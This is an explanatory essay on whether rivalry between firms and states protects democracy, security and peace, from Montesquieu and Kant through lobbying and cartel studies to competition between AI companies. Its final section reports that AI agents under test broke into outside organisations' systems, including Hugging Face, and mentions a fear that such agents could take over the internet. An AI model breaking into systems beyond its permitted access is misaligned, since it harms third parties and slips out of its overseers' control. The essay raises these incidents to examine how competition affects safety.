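# Does competition between firms and states protect democracy, security and peace?

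## What the claim says and which kinds of competition it covers

Economic competition is rivalry between firms for customers, or between states for wealth, capital and technology. Since the eighteenth century, many writers have argued that it also has political benefits. They say that rivalry between firms keeps any one person from owning everything that matters in politics, that a state with rivals would weaken itself too much by ruining its own people, and that nations that live by trade would lose too much by fighting. Critics have replied for almost as long that the same rivalry pays for armies, drives conquest and weakens the honesty that markets depend on.

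The dispute has returned over artificial intelligence. Several frontier developers (companies that train the most capable AI models of their time) are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Supporters of a race, whether between companies or between the United States and China, argue that rivalry will stop anyone from monopolising AGI, while opponents argue that it makes developers careless. Both sides borrow arguments from the older debate, often without checking whether those arguments were about firms, states, trade or weapons.

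Democracy here means a system in which people can choose and remove their rulers through elections, with enough freedom of speech and association for an opposition to organise. Peace means the absence of war between states, so two governments can be at peace even while one of them shoots its own citizens or conquers a people it does not recognise as a state. Security can refer to a state or to its inhabitants. A state is secure when others cannot conquer or coerce it, while security for its inhabitants means safety from violence and catastrophe, including any caused by their own government or industries. The two can conflict, for example when a larger arsenal makes the state more secure but puts its inhabitants in more danger.

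### Gentle commerce and its critics

Montesquieu gave the argument its classic form in *About The Laws in The Relation that they have with Commerce*, the twentieth book of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He argued that commerce inclines nations to peace because two nations that trade come to depend on each other, one having an interest in buying and the other in selling. He also held that commerce softens manners because it spreads knowledge of how other nations live. Historians call this the *doux commerce* or "gentle commerce" thesis. The philosopher Céline Spector points out that in dictionaries of the period, "commerce" meant human contact in general as well as buying and selling, so it is a little unclear whether contact or profit is supposed to keep the peace.

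Montesquieu was less optimistic about commerce than the people who quote him. He wrote that commerce unites nations but does not unite individuals in the same way, and that where people care only about commerce, they put a price on every human action and every moral virtue.

Adam Smith, in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), added an argument about power within a country. Feudal lords had used the produce of their land to feed large numbers of armed retainers, because they had little else to spend it on. Once merchants offered them luxuries, the lords spent their rents on themselves and let the retainers go. Without these men, they could no longer defy the courts.

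In his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*, Kant held that the spirit of trade cannot coexist with war and sooner or later takes hold of every people. The essay also describes two other routes to peace, which readers tend to merge with this one. First, Kant preferred many separate states, kept at peace by their balance and "their most vigorous competition", to a single despotism over all of them. Second, he argued that republics are more reluctant to go to war because the citizens who decide on it must bear its calamities themselves, whereas a ruler who owns the state gives up none of his pleasures, such as feasting or hunting. (By a republic he meant representative government with the executive separate from the legislature. He used "democracy" only for direct rule by everyone, which he thought despotic.) The essay collection *Kant and Modern Philosophy* connects this argument about republics with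 what is now called the democratic peace thesis, which drew fresh attention in the 1980s when scholars pointed out that democracies had not fought one another in the previous two centuries. That thesis concerns constitutions, whereas the commercial peace thesis holds that trade, investment or market economies make war between states less likely.

Kant also gave some of the harshest evidence against gentle commerce, the idea that trade makes states more peaceful. In *Perpetual Peace*, he wrote that Europe's commercial states treated visiting a foreign land as the same thing as conquering it. In India they brought in soldiers under the pretence of setting up trading ventures, then stirred up wars between the Indian states and spread famine. The sugar islands, worked by slaves, brought in no real revenue and mainly supplied sailors for European war fleets. According to the historians Kapossy,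 Nakhimovsky and Whatmore, it was evident to all of Kant's contemporaries that perpetual peace was impossible without dealing with economic competition among rival states and empires.

The economist Albert Hirschman recovered much of this history in *The Passions and the Interests* (1977). The book describes a hope he found in Montesquieu and the Scottish economist Sir James Steuart, that an expanding market would restrain rulers from arbitrary acts at home and power plays abroad. *Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (Hirschman, 1982) examines the market's effect on ordinary citizens and compares gentle commerce with its opposite, which Hirschman called the self-destruction thesis.

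The most detailed account Hirschman could find of how commerce improves people's conduct came from a commercial handbook by Samuel Ricard, first published in 1704. In Ricard's account, a merchant learns to be honest and prudent, or at least to appear so, because he is afraid to damage his credit. The self-destruction thesis holds that markets instead erode the morals they need. Fred Hirsch, an economist writing in 1976, argued that markets depend on truth, trust and restraint built up by earlier, more religious societies, and that the habit of seeking individual advantage uses these up. Hirschman thought both processes operate at once, so that market society constantly depletes and replenishes its moral basis, but he offered no way to measure either process and so left open which is stronger. A later review, *Moral Views*, found that the rival accounts of the market he described were still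 current, both as theories and as moral arguments.

### The strong form and the weak form

The strong form of the claim is that competition guarantees democracy, security and peace. A single clear failure would refute it, and Europe in 1914 seems to be one. The great powers had competing firms, traded heavily with one another and belonged to alliances of comparable strength, but they still went to war.

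Defenders can reply that 1914 was a failure of the old order, not a test of the market. The historian Arno Mayer, whose work Hirschman discusses, argued that the old aristocratic elites still ruled Europe, including Britain and France, up to the First World War, and that the war grew out of their reaction to the first signs of a threat to their rule. Mayer may be right, but this reply limits the guarantee to societies where markets have displaced every older power, and by his account no European country had reached that point. If defenders can say after every war that competition was still incomplete, no war can count as evidence against their claim.

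The weak form of the claim is that competition is one of several conditions that favour democracy, security and peace. Kant wrote of nature's "guarantee" of peace, but his view is closer to the weak form than that word suggests. He conceded that the guarantee does not let anyone predict peace as a matter of theory, and only makes the goal realistic enough that people have a duty to work for it. The economist Donald Boudreaux, blogging as DBx (2022), says more explicitly in *Quotation of the Day* that trade between nations promotes peace without guaranteeing it, just as an absence of trade does not guarantee war.

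A single war cannot refute the weak form, but comparisons between countries could. It would fail if countries with more competition turned out to be no more democratic, safe or peaceful than otherwise similar countries with less. It would also fail if the association were real but the causation ran the other way, for example because peace lets trade grow or because democratic governments break up monopolies. Statistical work on trade and war has to deal with this problem. The association might also hold for the past and still be a poor guide to the future, if the mechanism behind it stops working. Every state in the past two centuries needed soldiers and taxpayers, so we can learn little from their records about a state that can do without them.

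### Four arguments

People who make the claim usually have one of four mechanisms in mind, and slide between them.

The divided-power argument concerns firms and democracy.

1. Anyone who controls most of a country's wealth, jobs or means of communication can use that control to take political power or to keep it.
2. Competition leaves these things in many hands, so that a critic whom one employer or publisher turns away can go to another.

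If both premises hold, no owner, and no ruler allied with an owner, can cut the opposition off from money and an audience. Kant made a constitutional version of this argument. He thought even a race of devils could live under law, provided they could think, if a constitution set their selfish powers against each other so that each cancelled the ruinous effect of the other. The doubtful step is assuming that firms competing for customers are also rivals in politics, since they can still lobby together.

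The keeping-up argument concerns states and how they treat their people.

1. A state that falls behind its rivals in wealth or technology risks its independence, and its rulers risk their positions.
2. To keep up, rulers depend on the people, that is, on the willing work, taxes and military service of ordinary men and women.
3. People give these more readily to rulers who grant them rights and a share in government.

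Rulers under pressure therefore make concessions. Coercion sometimes works too, which weakens the third premise. AGI matters for the second premise because, if machines can do the work, rulers still face pressure to keep up with rivals but have less reason to bargain with the population.

The cost-of-war argument concerns exchange and peace.

1. Between some countries there is interdependence: each side would lose by breaking off trade or investment with the other.
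2. War breaks it off.
3. The people who decide on war feel the loss, or answer to those who do.

Governments in that position should choose war less often. The third premise does not hold for Kant's owner of the state, who loses nothing by fighting, however much his subjects trade.

The deterrence argument concerns strength and peace.

1. Governments attack when they expect to gain more than they lose.
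2. Under a balance of power, meaning a distribution of strength in which no state can dominate the rest, an attacker must expect to lose more than the prize is worth.

Deterrence between states doesn't require markets. Two countries with state monopolies and no trade between them could deter each other, as long as neither misjudges the other's strength or, as in the security dilemma, mistakes the other's defences for preparations to attack.

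These arguments can conflict in practice. If a government stops selling advanced machinery to a rival to preserve the balance of strength, it acts on the deterrence argument but gives up part of the interdependence that the cost-of-war argument depends on.

### Rivalry, exchange, votes and weapons

Two countries that trade with each other also compete. When one sells machine tools to the other, both gain, even if their carmakers are competing for the same buyers in a third country. The cost-of-war argument depends on the trade, while the keeping-up argument depends on the competition. Evidence that trade calms relations between governments therefore doesn't show that competition does, and it doesn't automatically apply to a technology race in which the two sides sell each other less and less.

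Hirschman made a similar point about markets. In the economist's ideal of perfect competition, many anonymous buyers and sellers take the price as given, so they don't need to bargain or meet again. The trust and familiarity that gentle commerce was supposed to create can grow only where markets fall short of that ideal. If he is right, making a market more competitive can weaken its civilising effect.

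The sociologist Georg Simmel, whom Hirschman quotes at length, instead traced the good side of rivalry to a third party whose favour the rivals seek. Two shopkeepers competing for a customer each have to get close to him and learn what he wants. This suggests a test for any kind of competition, which is to ask who the third party is. For firms it is the customer, and for states competing over wealth it may be investors or skilled migrants who could go elsewhere.

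In elections, voters choose between the competitors. Joseph Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), defined democracy as an arrangement in which individuals gain the power to decide through a competitive struggle for the people's vote. He intended the comparison with a market, but neither economic nor electoral competition guarantees the other. Chinese firms compete fiercely even though voters cannot remove the ruling party. For decades after independence, India held contested elections while government licences restricted who could enter an industry.

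In military competition, a state succeeds by being able to hurt its rival and doesn't have to please a third party, such as customers. Kant praised vigorous competition but wanted standing armies abolished, partly because they prompt states to outdo each other in numbers without limit. Eventually, he argued, an armed peace becomes a greater burden than a short war, and the armies themselves become a cause of attack. Competition in AI is hard to classify as either commercial or military because a developer can sell the same model to commercial customers and to an army.

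### The prisoner's dilemma, externalities and selection

According to Hirschman, the prisoner's dilemma was one reason critics began to doubt self-interest as a basis for society. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two parties does better by making one choice, whatever the other does, but when both make that choice, both end up worse off than if they had chosen differently.

In this example, two firms share a market worth 12 million a year. Each can keep a safeguard that costs 2 million or cut it. If both do the same, they split the market evenly. If only one cuts it, that firm undersells the other and takes 9 of the 12 million. Each missing safeguard also leads to accidents, and the lost trust costs each firm 2 million. The table gives yearly profit in millions, with Firm A's first.

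| | Firm B keeps the safeguard | Firm B cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps the safeguard** | 4, 4 | −1, 7 |
| **Firm A cuts it** | 7, −1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the safeguard, A earns 7 by cutting and 4 by keeping. If B cuts, A earns 2 by cutting and loses 1 by keeping. A does better by cutting either way, and so does B, so both cut and earn 2 each, when they would have earned 4 each if both had kept the safeguard. This is a race to the bottom, competition in which each rival cuts a safeguard because the others might. A fine of more than 3 million for cutting would make keeping the better choice whatever the other firm does, and firms that deal with each other year after year may sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate.

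A prisoner's dilemma can also work in the public's favour. Two firms would both earn more if both charged high prices, but each gains by undercutting the other, and their failure to cooperate keeps prices low. A cartel is an agreement between competitors to restrict output, price, quality or innovation. It lets them escape the dilemma at their customers' expense. So before concluding that a prisoner's dilemma between rivals is harmful, one has to ask who would be harmed if they escaped it.

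An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no part in the decision. The table would leave out, for example, any damage to people living near the factories. If each missing safeguard does them 5 million of damage, they lose 10 million when both firms cut, while the firms together earn 4 million. If the neighbours also bear all the accident costs, each firm earns 6 million when both cut and 4 million when both keep. The firms then no longer face a dilemma, and any agreement between them would be to cut, which still harms the neighbours. For some dangers in a race, as in the first case, the competitors themselves would welcome a binding rule. For others, as in the second, somebody outside the race has to impose it.

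Selection works without anyone calculating. Competitors differ, and the traits that help them survive become common over time. Suppose the director of Firm A keeps the safeguard on principle while Firm B cuts it. A loses 1 million a year until its money runs out, and B has 7 million a year to expand with. Eventually every surviving firm cuts the safeguard, though no director has changed his mind. Kant described a similar pressure among peoples: a people pressed by a strong neighbour must form itself into a state to defend itself. Selection can also favour decent traits, and Ricard's honest merchant prospers, but only where customers can find out who is honest, because the cheaper product sells better if they cannot tell a safe one from a dangerous one.

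## Competition between firms as a check on political power

Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of the divided-power argument in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Opposing a government takes money, and the opponent can lose his job. If the state is the only employer and owns every printing press, a critic has to ask the government to fund the campaign against it. If many private owners compete, he needs only a few rich backers, or one publisher who thinks his book will sell. This version also assumes that among many owners, somebody will help the opposition, out of conviction or for profit, even against the government's wishes.

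Friedman blamed the BBC's monopoly of British radio for keeping Churchill off the air in the 1930s, when he wanted to warn the country about Hitler. Friedman also pointed out that Hollywood screenwriters blacklisted as communists kept selling scripts under false names, because producers wanted good scripts. But the studios enforced the blacklist together even though they were competitors, because they feared Congress and the public. A writer turned away by one studio could not openly go to another.

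So having many owners does not guarantee that one of them will help. Competitors do not protect a publisher from a government that can ruin him with a tax inspection or a cancelled licence, and they may welcome his closure. He needs courts that will protect him. Friedman claimed only that capitalism is necessary for political freedom, and he listed fascist Italy, fascist Spain and tsarist Russia among the countries that had private enterprise without political freedom.

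His main target was state ownership. The ordoliberals worried as much about private power. They were economists and lawyers who gathered around Walter Eucken and Franz Böhm at Freiburg in the 1930s, and they had watched German cartels fix prices and use the proceeds to win privileges from the state. They wanted a government strong enough to enforce competition but with no authority to hand out favours. Böhm later called competition the most ingenious device in history for stripping people of power.

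Americans had reached a similar view earlier. Jefferson wanted the Bill of Rights to include freedom from monopolies. In 1914 the lawyer Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, argued that firms with power over a market would also seek power over politics, and the law professor Tim Wu revived his argument in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018). Brandeis and Wu object to size as such, while the ordoliberals objected to a firm's power over its market, so they would disagree about a very large firm with strong rivals.

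### Why one large firm lobbies and many small ones may not

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why the number of firms should affect lobbying. Suppose a tariff would be worth 12 million a year to an industry, and winning it takes 4 million of lobbying. Every firm benefits, whether or not it paid. A monopolist pays the 4 million and keeps 8 million. If two equal firms share the market, each gains 6 million from the tariff, so either would pay for all the lobbying rather than go without, though each would prefer the other to pay. With four equal firms, each gains only 3 million, so none will spend 4 million on lobbying, even though the four together would come out 8 million ahead. If two of the four merge, the new firm would gain 6 million, making the lobbying worthwhile.

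Competing firms can still lobby together through trade associations. If each of the four firms pays 1 million into a joint lobby, each ends up 2 million better off. A firm would gain even more by staying out while the others paid, but Olson described how associations keep their members by offering them things that outsiders can't get, such as market data or legal advice. The public finds it much harder to organise. Suppose the tariff costs a million customers 15 each. Together they lose more than the industry gains, but none of them would hire a lobbyist to save 15. Even a loose association of forty firms is well organised compared with these customers.

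Bombardini and Trebbi found that firms in concentrated industries are more likely to lobby alone, while firms in competitive ones are more likely to lobby through trade associations (cited in Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, *Political Power and Market Power*, 2024).

But competition also reduces the profit that firms can gain from lobbying, and an association can't change that by splitting the cost of lobbying among its members. In Cowgill and his colleagues' model, firms first lobby a regulator and then compete by choosing how much to produce. A favour such as a tariff raises what customers will pay for the firms' product. The more firms there are, the more of that gain they compete away by expanding output. Suppose the favour raises the most that any customer would pay, net of production costs, from 6 to 12. With *n* equal firms, the industry's total profit is *n*/(*n*+1)² times the square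 of that number, so the favour increases total profit by the following amounts.

| Number of equal firms | Industry's gain from the favour | Gain per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 27 |
| 2 | 24 | 12 |
| 4 | 17.3 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 0.9 |

A monopolist would pay up to 27 for this favour. Ten firms in a perfectly disciplined association would together pay at most 8.9. If the association also got its members to restrict output, they could recover the whole 27, but the association would then be a cartel.

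Some favours, such as a government contract or a subsidy for a single company, help one firm at a rival's expense. In an earlier version of the paper (March 2023), Cowgill and colleagues showed that a merger can reduce lobbying in such cases, because the two firms no longer compete for the regulator's attention. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether concentration produces more lobbying. More lobbying also doesn't always mean more capture, since two rivals who spend heavily against each other may block each other.

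### Evidence from mergers, and a model of protection

Cowgill and colleagues matched companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to records of their federal lobbying and campaign contributions from 1999 to 2017. They counted merging companies as one unit both before and after the merger, so that adding two budgets together would not look like an increase. One design tracked spending around the date of each merger, controlling for fixed and slow-moving differences between companies. The other compared companies that were more and less exposed to economy-wide waves of mergers.

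After the average merger, lobbying spending rose by between $70,000 and $180,000 per half-year, or roughly 15% to 35% of what the merging firms had spent before. The rise was larger when the companies were big and when they came from the same industry. Only 8% of firms lobbied at the start of the study, and a merger raised by about two percentage points the chance that a company would set up its first in-house lobbying operation. Once a company had one, it lobbied in 87% of the remaining periods. Trade associations also spent more, which fits the idea that a less competitive industry has more to gain from lobbying. The evidence on campaign contributions was weaker, and some specifications showed no significant effect.

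Companies might lobby more simply to get a merger approved, or because a bigger company attracts political attack. But there was little sign of a rise in lobbying before mergers, and a measure of political risk based on companies' earnings calls did not increase afterwards. Still, mergers don't happen at random, and these sums are small for large companies. McCarty and Shahshahani, whose descriptive study the paper cites, did not find a strong relationship between an industry's concentration and the concentration of its lobbying. The merger results are good evidence that concentration raises spending on influence in the United States, but they don't measure how much influence the money bought.

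A firm that wins protection from its competitors may then have more money to lobby for further protection. Callander, Foarta and Sugaya (2022), in *Market Competition and Political Influence*, modelled this loop with two firms and a policymaker who cares only about what she can extract from them. She can shut the leading firm's rival out of the market by setting a technology standard that only the leader meets, and the leader gives her a share of the extra profit.

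The loop has a limit, which Foarta, Callander and Sugaya (2021) explain in the longer discussion paper. A leader far enough ahead no longer needs protection, so the policymaker can no longer charge for it. To avoid this, she withdraws protection once the lead passes a certain point, which gives the rival a chance to catch up. The leader foresees this and stops investing just short of that point. The market ends up with a single protected firm and stagnant technology. Investment is never higher than it would be if the policymaker always protected the leader, and it is usually lower.

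This result suggests that the existence of rivals doesn't prove that power is divided. The policymaker in the model wants the weaker firm to survive because the leading firm pays her to keep it out of the market. In a version where an excluded firm eventually gives up for good, she loses leverage and investment rises, but the market still ends in monopoly. The model describes what a self-interested official would like to do, but it has no voters or courts, so it doesn't show how far a democracy would restrain her.

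In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), the economist Luigi Zingales called this loop, in which money buys political power that is then used to make more money, the "Medici vicious circle", after the family that ruled Florence. According to Foarta and colleagues, Zingales thought that whether the circle develops depends on factors such as the media market, campaign finance law and the independence of judges and prosecutors. Competition between firms is therefore one of several obstacles to it.

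Linking concentration to the decline of democracy itself is harder, because much else changed over the same years. Milner (2021), in *Is Global Capitalism Compatible with Democracy?*, reports that the number of liberal democracies fell from 41 in 2010 to 32 in 2020. She attributes the strain on democracy to inequality, personal insecurity and countries' exposure to one another's economies. Anyone who blames monopoly would have to show that it harmed democracy beyond what these factors explain.

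### Cartels and the Nazi state

Germany is the country most often cited as proof that monopoly leads to dictatorship. *De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing* (Crane 2023) cites one historian's estimates that Germany had 4 cartel agreements in 1865, 300 in 1900, 1,000 in 1922 and 2,100 in 1930. German courts enforced these agreements. In 1897 the US Supreme Court rejected the railways' argument that they should be allowed to fix prices because competition would be ruinous. Germany's highest court accepted the same argument from wood pulp makers that year. In 1925 Germany's chemical industry merged into a single firm, IG Farben.

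Senator Harley Kilgore, who led a wartime inquiry into the cartels, later wrote that their money and influence had made the Nazi seizure of power possible. Wu quoted Kilgore to support his argument that extreme concentration creates conditions ripe for dictatorship, though he added that no single cause explained fascism. In reply, *Tim Wu's Bad History* (Stapp, 2019) cited historians who had investigated the Nazi party's funding. Before 1933 the party got most of its money from membership dues and entrance fees. A police investigation in the Ruhr found no evidence of significant donations from big business in 1931, and leading industrialists gave several million marks to Hindenburg's campaign against Hitler in 1932. The historian Henry Turner found that Hitler had more support among small businessmen, who felt trapped between the cartels and the unions.

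However, big business was not uniformly hostile. Ferguson and Voth (2005), in *Betting on Hitler*, found that one firm in seven, including many of the largest, had substantive links to the Nazi party. Earlier studies had concentrated on executives, but Ferguson and Voth also counted members of supervisory boards, and on that basis the connected firms made up more than half of the Berlin exchange by market value. Between January and March 1933, the shares of these firms outperformed the rest by 5% to 8%. This reflects what investors thought the connections were worth once Hitler was in office, and is not evidence that the firms put him there.

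Daniel Crane, a law professor who has studied the occupation archives, accepts that big business mostly did not support Hitler before he became chancellor. In *Fascism and Monopoly* (2020) he argues that industrial concentration mattered afterwards, while Hitler was turning the chancellorship into a dictatorship. In January 1933 the Nazis held only three of eleven cabinet posts, and Hitler did not have full control of the army until August 1934. On 20 February 1933 he and Göring met about two dozen leading industrialists, and the banker Hjalmar Schacht demanded 3 million marks from them. The historian Thomas Childers thinks this was closer to extortion than to enthusiastic support, but he also says the money helped consolidate Hitler's rule.

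Donations were the smaller part of the big firms' help to the Nazis. Crane describes a bargain in which the firms helped the regime and the regime secured their profits. He thinks this bargain would have been much harder to make with thousands of small firms, because they had less to offer and no government could credibly promise them monopoly profits. The big firms also gave the Nazis an administration to use before the party had fully taken over the state's own. IG Farben employed 120,000 people and owned newspapers. Its head became National Deputy for Chemicals, and a similar deputy ran the coal industry from the coal cartel's offices. In July 1933 the regime gave its economics minister power to create compulsory cartels, and from 1936 it used the cartels to regulate markets and report on their members.

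That July decree can also be used against Crane's argument, because it shows that a dictator can order cartels into existence. Crane concedes that the Nazis might have built the system from scratch, and claims only that the existing one saved them a great deal of time. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Stapp quotes, asks what industrial concentration is supposed to explain about Russia, China, Cuba or Cambodia. Concentration was plainly not necessary for dictatorship in those countries. Crane's evidence does support the claim that a ruler can take over an economy faster when a few organisations already run it, which is relevant now that a handful of companies train the most capable AI models.

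Many of the German cartels consisted of scores of small and medium-sized firms, so a limit on company size would not have eliminated them. They were useful to the regime because their members had stopped competing. Crane adds that most of the conduct that produced this concentration would be illegal under current antitrust law. He therefore doubts that the German case shows a need for much stricter law today, though he thinks it shows that concentration is dangerous.

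After the war the Allies tried to reverse the concentration of German industry. The American Decartelization Branch, which had 94 lawyers and investigators at its peak, set out to teach Germans that "political democracy cannot long survive the disappearance of economic democracy". It was largely responsible for breaking up IG Farben and drew up a list of 70 more targets. General Lucius Clay, the military governor, wanted German industry to recover and blocked proposals to break up makers of ball bearings and locomotives. The programme was effectively over by 1949, and the breakup of IG Farben was its only substantial success.

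West Germany became a stable democracy even though many of its big firms survived. This counts against the Branch's belief that democracy there depended on dismantling the big combines, but the occupying army, the new constitution and rapid growth may also explain the outcome. The surviving firms also lost the freedom to form cartels at will, and in 1957 parliament passed a competition law that owed much to the ordoliberals. If that change helped democracy, it supports the ordoliberal version of the argument over the one that objects to size.

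### Markets without democracy, and democracies with giant firms

Singapore has one of the most open economies in the world, and the same party has governed it since 1959. Its firms compete hard for customers, but the state built the flats in which most residents live, owns large stakes in several of the biggest companies, and requires newspapers to have a permit. Competing firms don't control most of what Friedman's dissident would need, so a defender of Friedman can say that Singapore never met his conditions. That defence is fair, but it implies that competition in the markets for most goods is weak evidence about whether a government can silence its critics.

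In Chile, the military government that took power in a 1973 coup cut tariffs, freed prices and sold state companies while it tortured and killed its opponents. Voters rejected its leader, General Pinochet, in a 1988 plebiscite, and an elected president took office in 1990. Chile had already been a democracy for decades before the coup, with far more state control of the economy. Judging by this order of events, the market reforms deserve at most a modest share of the credit for the return of democracy, although their admirers sometimes credit them with it.

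China is a harder case for Friedman's argument, because private firms there have grown rich and numerous since the reforms of 1978. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised the country's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the authorities had halted the share sale of his payments company, Ant Group. It would have been the largest share sale ever. Ma largely disappeared from public view. Alibaba's strong competitors had no reason to defend him, and they had as much to fear from the government as he did.

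Democracies tend to have freer markets than dictatorships. In *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, Boix (2023) found that in the decades after the Second World War, democracies averaged 6.09 on a 0-to-10 index of economic freedom and dictatorships 4.88. Most of the gap remained after he allowed for income per head, and it was still about one point in the late 2010s. But the index measures how little the state intervenes, so a country with one giant private firm could score well. The pattern also did not hold in the nineteenth century, when governments left markets largely alone but few countries were democracies. As late as 1914, only about a fifth of independent states combined competitive elections with votes for all men.

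Boix himself argues that democracy and capitalism are compatible when the economy is rich and spreads its income widely. In *Capitalism and Democracy, Revisited* (Democracy and Autocracy, 2022), Evelyne Huber and John Stephens make the related argument that economic development favours democracy because it strengthens organised workers and their allies. On either account, markets could accompany democracy even if competition between firms does not protect it.

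The Nordic countries fit these explanations better than they fit Brandeis. For much of the twentieth century, companies linked to one family, the Wallenbergs, made up a large part of the Swedish stock market. Around 2000, Nokia alone accounted for more than half the value of the Helsinki exchange. Yet the Nordic countries are among the most secure democracies in the world. Their big firms sell mostly abroad and face foreign rivals, so they have less power over customers than their size at home suggests. But they are also large employers in small countries, and Brandeis would have expected them to dominate politics. About half or more of workers belong to unions, and political parties receive public money, so an opposition has sources of support that no company controls. With that support, democracy seems able to tolerate a good deal of concentration.

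### Business influence without monopoly

The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that breaking up large firms would leave most of business's political power intact. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he argued that business holds a privileged position in every market democracy because governments let private owners make the decisions on which jobs and growth depend. A government can't order a firm to invest, even though it can forbid the firm to do other things. If owners dislike a new tax and invest less, unemployment rises and voters punish the government. Ministers know this, so they look after business even without being lobbied.

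Firms can put pressure on a government without conspiring or holding a monopoly. If a thousand small manufacturers separately put off buying a machine, they can frighten a finance minister as much as one giant firm can. Competition may strengthen this pressure, because a firm that accepts higher costs out of public spirit loses business to one that has moved its factory elsewhere. Moving became much easier in the late twentieth century. According to Milner, net inflows of foreign direct investment rose from under 1% of world output in 1970 to 5.4% in 2007, but had fallen to about 1.9% by 2019.

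Lindblom's critics reply that business often loses. David Vogel, in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989), showed that American companies repeatedly lost political fights over pollution and consumer safety from the mid-1960s, when the economy was strong and voters believed that firms could afford the new rules. So business's political privilege varies with how much people fear for their jobs. This is consistent with Lindblom's claim that the privilege doesn't vary much with the number of firms.

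Defenders of markets can also use his argument to support their own side. If governments depend on investors, a ruler who seizes property or jails merchants will see capital leave. Hirschman found Montesquieu hoping for this restraint. But it restrains an elected majority that wants to tax a factory in the same way as a tyrant who wants to confiscate one. It protects whatever investors care about, which seems to be secure contracts and profits rather than free elections, judging by the foreign capital that has flowed into Singapore and China.

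## What competition between AI companies does to safety

AI companies compete for customers, staff and investors, who can all leave a company whose models do damage, and this gives companies a reason to add safeguards. But they also compete to release each new model first, and because careful testing takes time, they have a reason to cut safeguards too. Which reason is stronger depends mostly on who bears the harm a model causes and how much a company loses by releasing a model after its rivals.

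The effect of competition on AI safety became a public dispute in September 2026. Earlier that year, while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers without step-by-step instructions), the agents had broken into the systems of outside organisations, including the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should increase their models' capabilities more slowly, and that a commercial race to the bottom makes the dangers of AI worse.

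### Customers and courts

David Sacks, who chairs the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to go ahead and slow down without waiting for anyone's permission (Townhall, 2026). He wrote that they would face massive product liability if one of their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that the market already punishes models that act unpredictably or without authorisation. After the Hugging Face break-in, he thought, giving up some raw power for reliability was simply good business. Two days later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026).

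Whether a company profits from adding a safeguard depends on who would bear the damage and whether they could make the company pay for it. Suppose a safeguard costs 2 million and removes a 10% chance of 50 million in damage, which is an expected damage of 5 million. If the damage would fall on customers who understand the danger, they will pay up to 5 million more for the safer model, so the company profits by adding the safeguard. The company also gains by adding it if the damage would fall on strangers who can sue and win, because it saves 5 million in expected compensation. But if the strangers can't show which company's model hurt them, the company is 2 million better off without the safeguard.

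The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes many AI harms whose victims are often not the customers. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when this is the case, or when a harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, an AI system that makes intimate images of someone without their consent harms that person but gives the user what he wanted.

Liability also gives a company no extra reason to avoid damage beyond what it can pay for. If a company is worth 500 billion dollars, damage of 5 trillion costs its shareholders no more than damage of 500 billion. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, agents that behave like those in the Hugging Face attack, but are more capable, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

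Drug companies compete hard and still test their products for years, so competition alone doesn't make an industry careless. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this caution to regulators who must approve each drug, heavy liability, doctors and patients who prefer medicines with a proven record, and insurers. AI companies face few approval rules and unsettled liability law, and their customers struggle to judge how safe a model is. The drug industry partly supports Sacks's argument, because customers and courts do discipline drug makers, but a regulator also disciplines them and produces much of the evidence that customers and courts rely on.

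### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety without anyone being hurt first. He writes that Anthropic has aimed to get AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top. He explains how this works in a second essay, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and criticises on his blog, thezvi. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says that once a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says he has sometimes seen the same effect with customers and the press.

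This mechanism works only if companies compete for staff, since a recruit with only one possible employer can't turn it down for another. Staff must also be scarce, care about the practice, and be able to see which companies follow it.

Competition for staff may have led some AI companies to adopt safety policies similar to their rivals'. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models grow more capable, in September 2023. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. However, the British government had also asked leading companies for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023, so the order of events doesn't show that competition was the cause. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures,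 and that there is little evidence on how well these work over time.

A newer case is the embedded evaluator, an outside inspector with the same continuing access to a company as an employee. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI then did the same. But Mowshowitz reports that neither company is giving evaluators the full access it promised, to protect its intellectual property. If so, competition helped the promise spread, and the fear of losing secrets limited what the evaluators could see.

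Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic must stay near the front to have any influence, so it encourages rivals to race towards more powerful AI as well as better practices. He considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate, and on that view they don't make up for encouraging the race to more powerful AI. Amodei replies that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders can't easily check this, because they don't know what Anthropic would have earned otherwise.

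### The cost of being late

The *International AI Safety Report* points out that a firm that spends heavily on reducing risk may lose ground to one that puts speed first. In AI, the main cost of a safeguard is often delay. For example, if a new model would earn an extra 1 billion a month while it is the best on the market, three months of thorough testing costs the firm 3 billion in lost earnings, even if the testers cost almost nothing. The loss is much larger if customers who sign up with a rival in the meantime never come back.

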